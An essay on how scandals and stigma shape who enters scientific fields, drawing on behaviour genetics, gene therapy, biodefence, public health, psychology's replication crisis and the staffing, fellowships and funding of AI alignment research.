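Panofsky interviewed 36 behaviour geneticists, critics and commentators. An animal researcher told him that other scientists had shunned the topic once the dispute over intelligence polarised it. The researcher now described his own subject as genes that affect memory and avoided the words "intelligence" and "IQ". A mouse researcher complained that people who altered animals' genes to study the effects on behaviour did not consider themselves behaviour geneticists, rarely sent papers to the field's journals and never came to its meetings, although he had tried to persuade them.

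Molecular geneticists mostly kept away too. A 2002 survey by Hirschhorn and colleagues examined 166 links between genes and traits, each reported in more than one publication. Only 20 concerned behaviour, and all 20 involved psychiatric disorders. Some geneticists feared being associated with a stigmatised subject. Others told Panofsky that behaviour was hard to define and measure, or that estimating heritability was no great achievement. This second group avoided the field because they thought its prospects were poor, which is a learning effect.

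Dean Hamer is the best-known example for the claim that notoriety attracted people. He had studied the genetics of cancer for years and found it dull. In 1993 he reported a link between part of the X chromosome and male homosexuality. The "gay gene" made him famous, and he later wrote popular books, including one on a "God gene". Panofsky calls Hamer's story atypical, though he thinks others sought the same kind of attention to a lesser degree. Hamer said he wanted to study what "makes people tick", so curiosity could also explain his change of subject.

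In one interview, a British psychiatrist who took up genetics in the 1970s described his decision to enter the field. He recalled that a well-known colleague had called it an extraordinary thing to want to do. People at the Medical Research Council told him he had no future in the subject, because twin studies had already shown that genes contributed to schizophrenia and there was nothing more to study. He entered anyway. Such advice could have discouraged others, but the stated objection was scientific, not moral.

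The clearest departures followed a later crisis. In 1994 *The Bell Curve*, by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, revived Jensen's argument. The next year Glayde Whitney, president of the Behavior Genetics Association, used his address to call for research into genetic causes of racial differences in behaviour, and linked crime to race. Several people walked out. The association declined to censure Whitney, as Panofsky (2019) recounts in *Can Behavior Genetics Free Itself From Racial Supremacy*, an excerpt from his book. Two board members, Wim Crusio and the incoming president Pierre Roubertoux, resigned their positions. Some members left the association, including Roubertoux, who joined a new society.

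So the people known to have left were critics of Whitney, while the association took no action against him. This is the selection Panofsky's account predicts, though only among existing members. The scientists who spoke out most boldly all worked on animals. They did not need access to human twins or the goodwill of psychologists, and being linked to research on race gained them nothing, so they had little to lose by leaving.

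Researchers who stayed were not necessarily convinced by the racial claims. Fifty-two researchers, about two dozen of them leading behaviour geneticists, signed a statement in *The Wall Street Journal* that broadly endorsed *The Bell Curve*'s picture of IQ and said genes "could be involved" in racial gaps. One signatory told Panofsky that the field had no tools for explaining such gaps, and that finding genes for IQ would not help. Condemnation may therefore affect what careful people will say in public as well as whether they stay.

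The field's leadership gives a rough picture of its composition. Of the association's first 39 elected presidents, 18 studied human psychology, 11 studied animals, three were geneticists, two were psychiatric geneticists and five combined psychology with another specialty. Panofsky attributes the psychologists' dominance to career incentives. In psychology, a behaviour geneticist could win attention by fighting opponents or offering them new methods, while animal researchers gained little from the label in other fields. Yet the animal researchers who remained were the field's most committed members, partly because they had invested so much in it. The same career incentives might have led psychologists to dominate even if Jensen had never written his article.

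### How behaviour geneticists replied

Behaviour geneticists have mostly answered their critics by defending their science and their motives. In 1989 the historian Garland Allen attacked the field in The Scientist. Lykken replied for the Minnesota twin researchers in *Behavior Genetics Research*, objecting to words such as "dangerous" and "fascist" and complaining that Allen had attacked modern behaviour genetics in general while discussing only the Minnesota work. Panofsky makes the same complaint about the critics, but draws a less flattering conclusion about its effects. Another researcher told Panofsky that finding a genetic component in reading disability was not a reason to cut special education and that his colleagues intended "exactly the opposite".

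After Whitney's speech, the behaviour geneticist Nicholas Martin said that most members knew how explosive their subject could be and tried to stay out of politics. He found it galling that one insensitive person could undo their efforts in an evening. If he was right about the majority, the field had not filled up with provocateurs. But a few provocateurs could produce the same public disputes if the majority was unwilling to discipline them.

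The field also won over some of its opponents. From about the 1980s, leading members offered their methods and twin data to other psychologists, a strategy they called "giving the field away". Jerome Kagan, who had criticised Jensen's article in 1969, later became an ally, as did Theodore Wachs. Sandra Scarr subtitled her 1986 presidential address, *Three cheers for behavior genetics* (1987), "Winning the war and losing our identity". If psychologists could use the methods without joining the field, its success partly explains its weakness as a community.

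Much of the science has also held up. Turkheimer (2016), in *Weak Genetic Explanation 20 Years Later*, agrees with the psychologist Robert Plomin and colleagues that many of the field's discoveries are robust and replicable, but is sceptical about how much they explain. This counts against the idea that only poor scientists were willing to stay. It is less relevant to the complaint that research narrowed to heritability after Jensen, because narrow findings can also replicate.

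### Economists and sociologists arrive

Around 2010, economists and sociologists began to study the genetics of education, income and similar outcomes. A genome-wide association study tests about a million points in people's DNA, one at a time, for a correlation with a trait. At the usual threshold of 5%, that many tests would produce thousands of false positives by chance. Researchers therefore divide 0.05 by a million and accept only results with a probability of less than 0.00000005 of arising by chance. Each point has a tiny effect on behaviour, so a study needs an enormous sample to detect it at this threshold.

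In 2011 the economists Daniel Benjamin, David Cesarini and Philipp Koellinger helped found the Social Science Genetic Association Consortium, which pools data from many research groups. Its first large study, by Rietveld and colleagues in *Science* in 2013, covered 126,559 people and found three genetic variants linked to years of schooling, each accounting for about 0.02% of the variation. By 2018 Lee and colleagues had found 1,271 such variants using data on 1.1 million people. A polygenic score, which adds up a person's variants weighted by their estimated effects, then accounted for 11–13% of the variation in schooling among people of European ancestry. Part of that reflects family circumstances that are correlated with the genes.

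The new methods suited social scientists well. Once a survey includes a polygenic score, an economist can analyse it like any other variable, without a laboratory or a register of twins. Behaviour geneticists had made a similar pitch before. One told Panofsky that he was always assuring psychologists, "You don't have to be a geneticist to do this stuff."

New names may also have helped, since someone who works in "genoeconomics" or "sociogenomics" needn't mention behaviour genetics or its history. But economists were using "genoeconomics" by 2008, before they had any reliable results, so the name was not enough to make the work productive.

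The consortium also adopted stricter practices. It posted its analysis plan in advance, checked findings in separate samples and published an FAQ explaining to the public that the variants did not determine anyone's education. These practices probably reassured careful people who knew the subject's past, but they are hard to separate from the methods, because pooling data from dozens of groups required common rules anyway.

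Most of the newcomers also had the protection of keeping posts in economics or sociology departments, where they could return to other topics if the work became too controversial. A doctoral student trained only in behaviour genetics would have had more to lose. Finding out which of these factors mattered would require asking both the entrants and social scientists with the same skills who chose not to use genetic data.

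### Misused data and restrictions on access

The same large data sets have led to a new scandal. In *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'*, McIntire (2026) reports that a small group used data from two American studies of child development in at least 16 papers claiming biological evidence for racial differences in intelligence. The data came from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, with more than 11,000 children, and a Philadelphia study of about 9,500. Mainstream geneticists reject the papers as biased and unscientific.

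Most of the group could not have obtained the data themselves, because the NIH gives access only to tenure-track professors and senior scientists with their institution's approval. One member, Bryan Pesta, a management professor at Cleveland State University, applied for the Philadelphia data in 2018, saying he would study brain size and cognitive differences between men and women. A collaborator had suggested this in an email as "a sneaky way" to study race. The group published a paper on ancestry and intelligence in 2019, and the NIH ordered Pesta to stop and began an investigation. About a year later, with the investigation still open, the agency approved his request for the ABCD data.

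In 2021, the NIH suspended Pesta's access for three years, its most severe penalty up to then, and his university fired him in 2022. Pesta denies misleading the agency and says he was punished for his views. A federal judge ruled that the university had fired him for misconduct with the data, not for the content of his research, and an appeals court agreed in November 2025. His collaborators have continued to publish papers that cite the ABCD data.

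People disagree about how to respond to the misuse of research data. The ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* condemns the misuse and says the data contained no names or addresses. The National Association of Scholars, a conservative group, describes the response as an "activist outcry to censor such data". According to the blog post *Genetic discrimination*, the geneticist Alexander Gusev wants permanent bans for anyone who leaks data and loud, plain criticism of bad papers. He thinks extra paperwork does little to stop people who are willing to lie.

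Paperwork has still increased. In spring 2025 Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville, was starting a project with ABCD data when he learned that a federal security standard for highly sensitive information now applied to it. Michelman (2026) reports in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* that scientists have resorted to workarounds. The newspaper investigation can't have caused these rules, which came months earlier. The NIH also had other worries, including a researcher in China who obtained ABCD data in 2024 by faking an affiliation with an American university.

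The security rules became stricter, but one rule about subject matter became looser. The NIH discourages "stigmatizing research", and within weeks of President Trump taking office in 2025, it removed skin color, ancestry and ethnicity from the description of such research for one large genetic database. Newcomers must now meet more technical requirements to study topics such as sleep or addiction, while that database's guidelines discourage racial comparisons less explicitly. If Gusev is right about paperwork, these changes together could deter more honest researchers than dishonest ones.

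Known misuse of NIH genetic data is rare. Government records list at least 63 cases since 2007 in which data reached the wrong people, were used for unapproved purposes or became vulnerable to theft. The NIH approved more than 92,000 access requests in that period, so there was fewer than one known case per thousand approvals. Congress's auditors warned in 2025 that the NIH lacked the resources to monitor downloads properly and might be missing violations.

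### Does condemnation remove careful people or bad work?

Panofsky's account suggests that condemnation drove out careful people and left provocative ones behind. Supporters of condemnation hope it will remove bad work and make the field safer for everyone else. Both can happen at once. Suppose a field has 100 careful researchers and 20 careless ones, and condemnation drives out 50 careful researchers and 15 careless ones. The share of careful researchers rises from 83% to 91% even though half of them have left, so a study that reported only shares would show an improvement and miss the loss.

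The two outcomes predict different things, which researchers could measure:

| What to measure | If careful people leave | If bad work goes |
|---|---|---|
| Replication of leavers' earlier findings | Better than for those who stay | Worse than for those who stay |
| Quality of newcomers' previous research | Falls | Holds steady or rises |
| Criticism of weak papers by others in the field | Becomes rarer | Continues or increases |
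| Papers making the condemned claim | Continue | Decline, and don't reappear elsewhere |

Researchers would have to measure how carefully scientists work separately from their politics and conclusions, since opponents of Whitney were not necessarily better scientists and a provocative person can do sound experiments. Reviewers could judge the methods of old papers without seeing the authors' names or the results. Researchers would also need a comparison field, because research quality may change in every field as samples grow and journals tighten their standards.

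The last row of the table matters because condemned work can move elsewhere instead of disappearing. After 1995, Whitney wrote for a white nationalist magazine. Pesta's group published its 2019 paper in a journal that Pesta edited, and the paper's claims have since reached large audiences on social media. Mainstream geneticists may be better off without such work, but the public still sees it, perhaps with fewer informed people to answer it.

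Some of the necessary records already exist. The Behavior Genetics Association's membership lists from before and after 1995 could show who left and who replaced them, and their publications would show how careful they were. For the new restrictions, NIH records show who applied for genetic data each year. If first-time applications from smaller universities fell sharply after spring 2025 while established users kept applying, the rules were probably keeping newcomers out. If applications fell equally among researchers who use only sensitive non-genetic data, that would point to the security requirements. If they fell more among researchers studying behaviour, that would suggest stigma.

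## How fields regain newcomers, and when a crisis attracts them

Gene therapy treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, usually carried by a modified virus. The field lost much of its standing after a patient died in 1999, but it is now several times larger than it was then. Nuclear engineering also recovered for a time as its job market improved, and AI recovered when neural networks began to work. Whether results, rules or money returned first is clearer for gene therapy than for the other two fields.

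### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a mild form of OTC deficiency, an inherited disorder in which ammonia builds up in the blood. In September 1999 he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers hoped eventually to treat babies with the severe form, and did not expect the trial to help him. They gave him the missing gene in an adenovirus, a type of cold virus. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

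*The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (Distillations, 2019) describes the serious failings that investigators soon found. The researchers had not told Gelsinger about earlier patients' side effects, or about two monkeys that died after high doses of adenovirus. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had a stake in the company that owned the technology. Across the field, federal agencies revealed that 691 volunteers in gene therapy experiments had died or fallen ill in the previous seven years, and that researchers had reported only 39 of these cases promptly, as the rules required. A student who avoided the field after reading this was responding to real problems.

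Some scientists already thought gene therapy had promised too much. In 1995 the NIH asked a panel whether the $200 million a year it was spending on the field was being used well. The panel found that only a minority of trials could yield useful basic information, and the NIH moved money into basic research, according to Distillations' *Gene Therapy's Dark Ages* (2025).

Jennifer Doudna, later known for CRISPR gene editing, was then a young biochemist with no connection to gene therapy. She told Distillations that the term "gene therapy" became "kind of a black label" and that scientists didn't want it in their grant applications. She was recalling events from twenty years earlier, and nobody seems to have counted how many people changed their wording.

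A second shock followed within a few years. Doctors had used a virus to deliver a gene to children with SCID-X1, who are born without a working immune system. The treatment worked, but in some children the virus inserted the gene next to one that can cause cancer. Five of 20 patients developed leukaemia within two to six years, according to *Gene Therapy for Retinal Degenerative Diseases*. In January 2003 the FDA, the US drug regulator, halted all trials that used this type of virus in blood stem cells. It eased the ban that April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*.

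The number of gene therapy trials in the United States fell from 91 in 1999 to 34 in 2001, according to Zimmer (2013) in WIRED. Stigma was only one possible cause. The FDA had suspended human research at Wilson's institute, regulators were inspecting trials more often, and the dotcom crash had wiped out the biotech money start-ups were counting on.

### Who stayed in gene therapy

Wilson's institute, which had employed more than 200 people, closed, and the government barred him from running clinical trials for five years. He thought about leaving science, but a mentor at the drug company SmithKline Beecham persuaded him to continue, and the company gave him a grant to look for safer viruses.

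Wilson's group turned to adeno-associated viruses, or AAVs, which provoke little immune reaction. He had studied one during the boom but set it aside because adenoviruses delivered genes more efficiently. By 2005 the group had found about 300 new AAVs, including one that was a hundred times as efficient in the liver as the existing version, and was supplying them to other laboratories. The shock changed what Wilson worked on, and his new work later helped the whole field. Other scientists had been developing AAVs since the 1980s, so the field might have switched to them anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

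Most academics seem to have stayed. The field's professional society drew 2,100 participants to its annual meeting in 1999, according to Smaglik's *Genomes and Gene Therapy*, and had about 2,000 members ten years later. Attendance and membership are different measures, so the field could have lost a moderate number of people, but a mass departure seems unlikely. In Gellene's *David M. Bodine Q&A*, Bodine, the society's president in 2009, said the field was growing in universities but had more or less lost its biotech researchers.

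Wilson kept his professorship throughout, but the staff who left his institute had no such protection, and nobody appears to have tracked what happened to them. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) looks more broadly at research subfields that suddenly lost scientific attention. More than 80% of these subfields still received new grants afterwards, and their funding fell much more slowly than it had risen. But people who had joined late published less than early entrants, both five and ten years after the collapse. The collapse may have damaged their careers, or they may have been less productive from the start.

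### Results, rules or money

| Years | Treatments and rules | Trials, money and people |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Gelsinger dies | 117 new trials worldwide |
| 2000–03 | Stricter monitoring; leukaemia cases | US trials fall; start-up money disappears |
| 2008–09 | Patients with inherited blindness regain some sight | 120 new trials in 2008; almost no industry money |
| 2012 | First approval in the European Union | New trials begin to rise again |
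| 2015 | | 163 new trials |
| 2017–18 | Three approvals in the United States | Companies spend $22 billion on acquisitions in 2018 |

New safety rules came first, but they were apparently not enough to restore confidence, because investors did not return in the early 2000s. They were still absent in 2009, although the results were good by then. BioWorld reported that no one from the drug industry attended that year's meeting, where researchers described blind patients who could now read three or four lines of an eye chart, and a trial in which all 15 children with another immune disorder were alive and well, some of them eight years after treatment.

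A decade after Gelsinger's death, a financial analyst told BioWorld that a "perception" of safety problems remained. He also doubted that companies could profit from treating rare diseases. Bodine put more of the blame on the recession.

Universities had meanwhile resumed trials, mostly with grants from the NIH and charities. Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues (2017), in *Gene therapies development*, counted new trials worldwide and found that the number passed its 1999 peak in 2008, four years before the first European approval. Public money therefore paid for the good results, and private money came after them.

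Hanna and colleagues suggest that the European approval of Glybera may have been the turning point for investors. Glybera used one of the AAVs that Wilson's group had worked on. But Carter (2011) reported in *The Resurgence of Gene and Cell Therapy* that large companies were already showing interest a year before the approval, and credited the clinical results of the previous three or four years. Glybera also gave investors little reason to expect profits, since it cost about €1.1 million per patient and the French health authority declined to recommend it. Its approval may have mattered mainly because it showed that a gene therapy could satisfy a regulator.

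People returned to gene therapy along with the private money. By 2014 companies were competing for scientists with experience in the field, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene therapy hot again as success stories roll in* (2014). Attendance at one industry meeting rose from 350 in 2006 to about 900 in 2017 and more than 1,200 in 2018 (MedCity News' *Meeting's nearly fourfold attendance growth highlights cell, gene therapies' rise*). These counts include both newcomers and people who had left and returned.

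### The He Jiankui affair

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Ordinary gene therapy changes only the patient's own body, but changes to an embryo can pass to later generations. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

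Gene therapy kept growing. The professional society's annual meeting had 3,478 attendees in May 2018, according to ASGCT (2018), and about 4,500 the following spring. Patient Worthy's *Gene Therapy Conference Jammed With Attendees as Excitement Rises* (2019) says that attendance had doubled in two years, but the rise was about 70% based on the society's own figures. The number of new trials did not fall until 2020, and Clinical Trials Arena attributes that fall mainly to the pandemic.

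Spending on acquisitions fell from $22 billion in 2018 to $9.8 billion in 2019, according to the Barron's article *Gene Therapy Has Lost Support on Wall Street*. This is weak evidence of a reaction to the scandal, because a single large purchase can change the total.

After He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited human embryos, gene therapy had two advantages that it lacked in 1999. It had approved treatments, so students could see that the work helped people. Gene therapists could also truthfully say that they did not edit embryos, and most of them had condemned He as strongly as anyone. An effect on newcomers would be most likely in embryo research, and a gene therapy conference would not reveal it.

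### Deaths and successes since 2025

In March 2025 a six-year-old girl in Shanghai died a week after receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment aimed at her brain. The researchers published a paper in *Nature* in February 2026 that concealed her death and the warning signs in animals. *Science* and Retraction Watch revealed the death that July, as Gesund.at's *Gentherapie im Fokus* (2026) recounts. In November the authorities announced that the lead scientist, Qiu Zilong, and the paper's first author were dismissed and barred from government science projects for five years, according to Huxiu's *FDA放行、猴实验过关，3岁发育迟缓女童基因治疗65小时后离世* (2026).

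A three-year-old girl died in September 2025, about 65 hours after treatment in an American trial run by Capsida Biotherapeutics. The company had modified the shell of AAV9, one of the AAVs that Wilson's group had found, so that it would pass from the blood into the brain. Wilson had warned in 2018 that high doses of AAVs harmed animals. Capsida closed the trial, along with a Parkinson's trial that used the same shell and had not yet treated anyone, according to a second Huxiu article.

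Other warnings followed in 2026. The FDA halted a trial for Hunter syndrome for the second time that year after investigators found masses on the spines of five patients (Alvarado, *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*). Novartis confirmed nine reported cases of tumours in patients who had taken Zolgensma, its treatment for a fatal muscle-wasting disease (McKenzie, 2026, *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*). These reports do not establish that Zolgensma caused the tumours.

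Over the same period, the FDA approved a gene therapy for hearing loss, and a CRISPR drug for a rare swelling disorder succeeded in a late-stage trial, according to BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy*. Gene therapy also produced positive results in patients with OTC deficiency, the disorder Gelsinger had (Meyer, *Groundbreaking Gene Therapy Study Shows Positive Results for Patients*, 2026).

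It is too early to tell whether the deaths have put off newcomers, and financial problems will again make their effect hard to separate. The society's president, Terence Flotte, estimates that companies have dropped more than 100 rare-disease gene therapies since 2023 because they feared commercial failure, although the treatments had not failed (BioPharma Dive). A student who chooses another subject in 2027 may do so because children died or because companies stopped hiring.

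### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

Gene therapy had to win people back after its crisis, but some crises attract people from the start because they raise demand for people who might prevent the next one.

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The NIH had been spending roughly $50 million a year on biodefence, research to protect people from biological weapons. By 2004 it was spending about $1.6 billion, and the budget stayed above $1 billion for years afterwards.

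Researchers moved into biodefence as funding for it grew. In 2005 more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter to the NIH. They wrote that its infectious disease institute had awarded 33 grants mentioning the main bioweapons agents in 1996–2000 and 497 between 2001 and January 2005. They complained that grants for other disease-causing microbes had fallen by 27%. The NIH's leaders replied that microbiology would not otherwise have received the biodefence money.

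In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) examined papers on anthrax and Ebola and, unlike the retraction studies, measured the rate at which new authors entered the field. They found that the field expanded after 2002 despite strict new security rules, although each paper required two to five times as much research funding as before. Interest in the field lasted because the funding continued. Many of the new authors probably came from other parts of microbiology, since a scientist who studied one bacterium could learn to study another.

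Yet the attacker may have been a biodefence researcher. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Newspapers had reported suspicions of a laboratory insider as early as 2002, while the budget was still rising, so Congress evidently thought the country needed more biodefence researchers even if one of them was responsible.

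### Public health schools and COVID-19

The number of applicants to master's programmes in public health rose by 20%, to nearly 24,000, for the academic year that began in autumn 2020, AP reported that November, citing figures from the schools' association. Most applicants were choosing a degree or changing career, so the figure is close to a direct measure of entry.

Applications to public health programmes surged only briefly, falling again once the emergency had passed. Applications to American medical schools, which have been recorded for longer and more completely, followed the same pattern.

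| Year of entry | Applicants to US medical schools | New students |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,030 | 22,239 |
| 2021 | 62,443 | 22,666 |
| 2022 | 55,188 | 22,712 |
| 2023 | 52,577 | 22,981 |

Medical school applicants rose by 18% in 2021, but new students rose by only 2%, because the schools had few extra places. By 2023 there were fewer applicants than before the surge. Some people may have applied a year or two earlier than planned. Lockdowns also gave people time to fill in the forms, and a weak job market made study more attractive, so admiration for doctors can't explain the whole rise.

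During the pandemic, many students sought to enter public health while officials in the field were being threatened. In a 2021 survey of state and local health departments, about a third of staff were thinking of leaving within a year. Nearly half of the departments' 2017 employees had left by 2021, with the heaviest losses among the young. Many Americans blamed health officials for closing schools and businesses, while others saw them as the people who could end the pandemic.

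The new students did not necessarily replace the staff who left. Before the pandemic, only about one in six employed public health graduates worked for government. Students were right to think that the work was needed, but that didn't guarantee them a job, because much of the emergency money for health departments was temporary. In 2025 the federal government moved to cancel about $11 billion of what remained.

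### Psychology's replication crisis

Psychology's crisis began in 2011, when a respected journal published evidence for extrasensory perception and the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel admitted to inventing data. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, reported the results of repeating 100 published experiments. Only 36% of the repeats found a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the original studies.

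Research on the reliability of science, often called metascience, grew quickly. Psychologists set up a research centre in 2013 and a professional society in 2016. They also promoted registered reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the result. One journal introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 offered it within a decade. Interest in metascience has lasted about fifteen years and spread to other disciplines.

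Most of the early reformers came from inside the discredited field. They knew which methods were weak, and their own findings were at risk. Statisticians and medical researchers joined them. Many reformers kept ordinary posts in psychology departments and studied reliability alongside another subject, so the growth in papers and projects overstates the number of new careers.

The replication crisis does not seem to have driven students out of psychology. American universities awarded about 101,000 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2010–11 and 127,000 in 2020–21, a rise of about 26%, compared with 20% for all subjects. But most psychology students never plan to run experiments, and many may not have heard of the crisis when they enrolled. Doctoral applications in social psychology, the worst-affected area, would therefore be a better test.

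Reform has been less successful at restoring public trust. In *No Replication, No Trust?*, Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020) told people that many psychological findings had failed to replicate. Their trust in psychology fell, and telling them about the reforms did not restore it. Researchers who study the problem can gain standing among scientists while the public's opinion of the field stays low.

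### Cause or remedy

These cases differ in whether people saw the specialty as the cause of the harm or as the remedy for it. Virology and biodefence make the closest comparison, because both involve experiments on dangerous microbes and require much the same skills of students. Congress paid for more of this research after 2001 because it saw the work as protection, but after 2020 many politicians restricted it because they saw it as a possible source of the pandemic.

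The choice model can include both effects. Suppose stigma is 3, as in the worked example, but the crisis also makes the work seem more important. If that raises everyone's interest by 1, 750 people enter instead of 625, the same effect as the pay rise considered earlier. If it raises interest by 2.6, all 1,000 enter, even though stigma is still 3. An unpopular field can therefore still attract people if enough of them think they can fix what went wrong.

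This may explain why accounting frauds attracted public-spirited students in the study by Carnes and colleagues. Accountants can catch fraud as well as commit it, so students who want to prevent harm have a reason to join the profession. They would have little reason to join a field that they thought could only cause harm.

A field seen as the remedy for a crisis also needs paid posts if its growth is to last. Biodefence had years of funding, while public health had a surge of applicants but too little permanent funding to employ them. Psychology's reformers needed less money because they already had posts and could change topic without leaving them.

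The public's view of a specialty after a scandal depends partly on whether people can distinguish it from the work that caused the scandal. Gene therapists could point to a clear difference between treating patients and editing embryos. Psychologists who repeat experiments are harder to distinguish from those whose results fail to replicate, because they have the same job title and often work in the same department. Researchers could measure this directly by asking students, soon after a scandal, whether they think a particular specialty makes another scandal more or less likely, and then tracking what those students choose to study.

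## What past shocks have done to recruitment in alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Most people who join the field see it as a remedy for the dangers of AI, yet some work at the companies that build the most capable models. The field is small and growing quickly, so a shock would probably slow its growth without reducing its size, which is much harder to see than a drop in attendance at a recruitment fair.

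### Who does the research

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author had estimated 300 and 100 respectively three years earlier. "AI safety" is broader than alignment research, and the technical list includes security start-ups, forecasters and organisations that train researchers.

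The author listed 70 technical organisations and estimated each one's headcount from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Each final number was "an intuitive guess". Sorting the active organisations by type shows roughly who employs these people.

| Type of employer | Technical staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits, start-ups and training programmes | 332 | 55% |
| University groups | 131 | 22% |
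| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | 15% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |

The companies' share is probably too low because the count includes only teams that work full time on safety, which leaves out engineers who do some safety work alongside other things. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the list has 30.

Part of the apparent doubling since 2022 comes from better counting. The organisations on the new list that already existed in 2022 are counted as having about 390 people that year, compared with the earlier estimate of 300. But 390 is too high, because the method uses each organisation's latest size for every year it existed. The true growth over the three years was probably between 55% and 100%. Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years keep rising as the author finds people missed in earlier counts, and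 suggested that the current total might also need to rise by 50–100%.

### How newcomers enter

Many newcomers enter alignment research through fellowships, which pay them to do a research project under an experienced mentor. MATS, the best known, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, and some fellows could stay for another six months or more. The mentors came from companies, non-profits and the British government's AI institute.

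MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives the number of people who completed an application for each of the last five programmes.

| Programme | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

Summer programmes attract more applicants than winter ones, so it is best to compare summers. Summer applications rose by 23% from 2024 to 2025 and by 52% from 2025 to 2026. People applied for summer 2026 before that autumn's resignations and criticism of AI companies.

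According to MATS (2026), MATS made about 120 offers that summer, or roughly one for every 18 applicants. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the programme, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate includes everyone who applied at the first stage, and was about 7% among those who completed every stage. Acceptance rates from different programmes are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same denominator.

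Application counts also overstate the number of people interested, because one person can apply to several fellowships and reapply the next year. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Pranjal Garg describes applying for AI safety positions for months, mostly without success. Garg also collected the projects offered by four fellowships and saw the projects as bets by senior researchers on what newcomers should learn.

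Even so, MATS could have filled every place for summer 2026 nine times over with half as many applicants. The number of fellows is therefore almost useless for measuring stigma.

Fellowship graduates also face a shortage of places. Research fellowships across the field were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff counted a year earlier. Organisations often can't take on more juniors because they have too few senior people to supervise them. Kidd estimated that applications for MATS fellowships were growing by more than 50% a year, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing by about 25%.

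MATS reports that 75% of people who took part before 2026 now work in the field. If that figure comes from its alumni survey, it is probably too high, because MATS warns that mostly engaged and successful former fellows answer it.

Alignment research requires less training to enter than nuclear engineering. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 40% of the former fellows who responded had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate. Someone who becomes interested in the subject can therefore start research within about a year. A shock to recruitment should also affect employers quickly, without the four-to-ten-year delay seen in nuclear engineering.

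Some companies now recruit people who are well into their careers. In autumn 2026 Anthropic (2026) invited professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers to work on its research for between six weeks and six months, with no background in machine learning required. It paid the equivalent of $350,000–500,000 a year. MATS offers fellows free housing and $19,200 for just under twelve weeks, or about $85,000 a year, which is well above what the NIH scale pays a new postdoc. Many young scientists no longer have to give up pay to enter alignment research, as they did when the work depended on small charitable grants.

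### Who pays for it

Much of the money outside the companies still comes from a few philanthropic funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It and two other funders, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a non-profit that secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)).

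Nobody can calculate the field's total funding precisely. The amounts in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, are often best guesses from public information, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. According to a footnote in a copy of the bulletin, Coefficient Giving reportedly gave away around $1 billion in 2025 for all causes, but the total of its unpublished AI safety grants is unknown.

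### The collapse of FTX

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. It popularised AI safety together with the rationalists, an overlapping community interested in clear thinking, and many early alignment researchers came from one or both groups. Effective altruism's richest young supporter was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

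FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Prosecutors accused its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. His philanthropic fund, the FTX Future Fund, had opened in February 2022. According to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, it gave about $132 million in its first four months, including about $32 million for AI safety, and promised roughly $160 million more that it never paid. The fund was large for a field of a few hundred people.

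*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) reports that some academics at leading universities never received money they had been promised, and that others tried to return their grants before a court could order them to. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost grants, and eventually gave $753,162 to help individuals among them change career plans. It made separate grants to organisations.

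A donor's fraud is no evidence about whether alignment research is sound, so FTX would have been an unusually good test of stigma if the money had survived, much like the political attack on NIH grant holders that Kempner studied. But places disappeared at the same time as the movement's reputation, which makes the effect of stigma hard to isolate. Some people also learned something from the scandal about the judgement of leaders who had welcomed Bankman-Fried.

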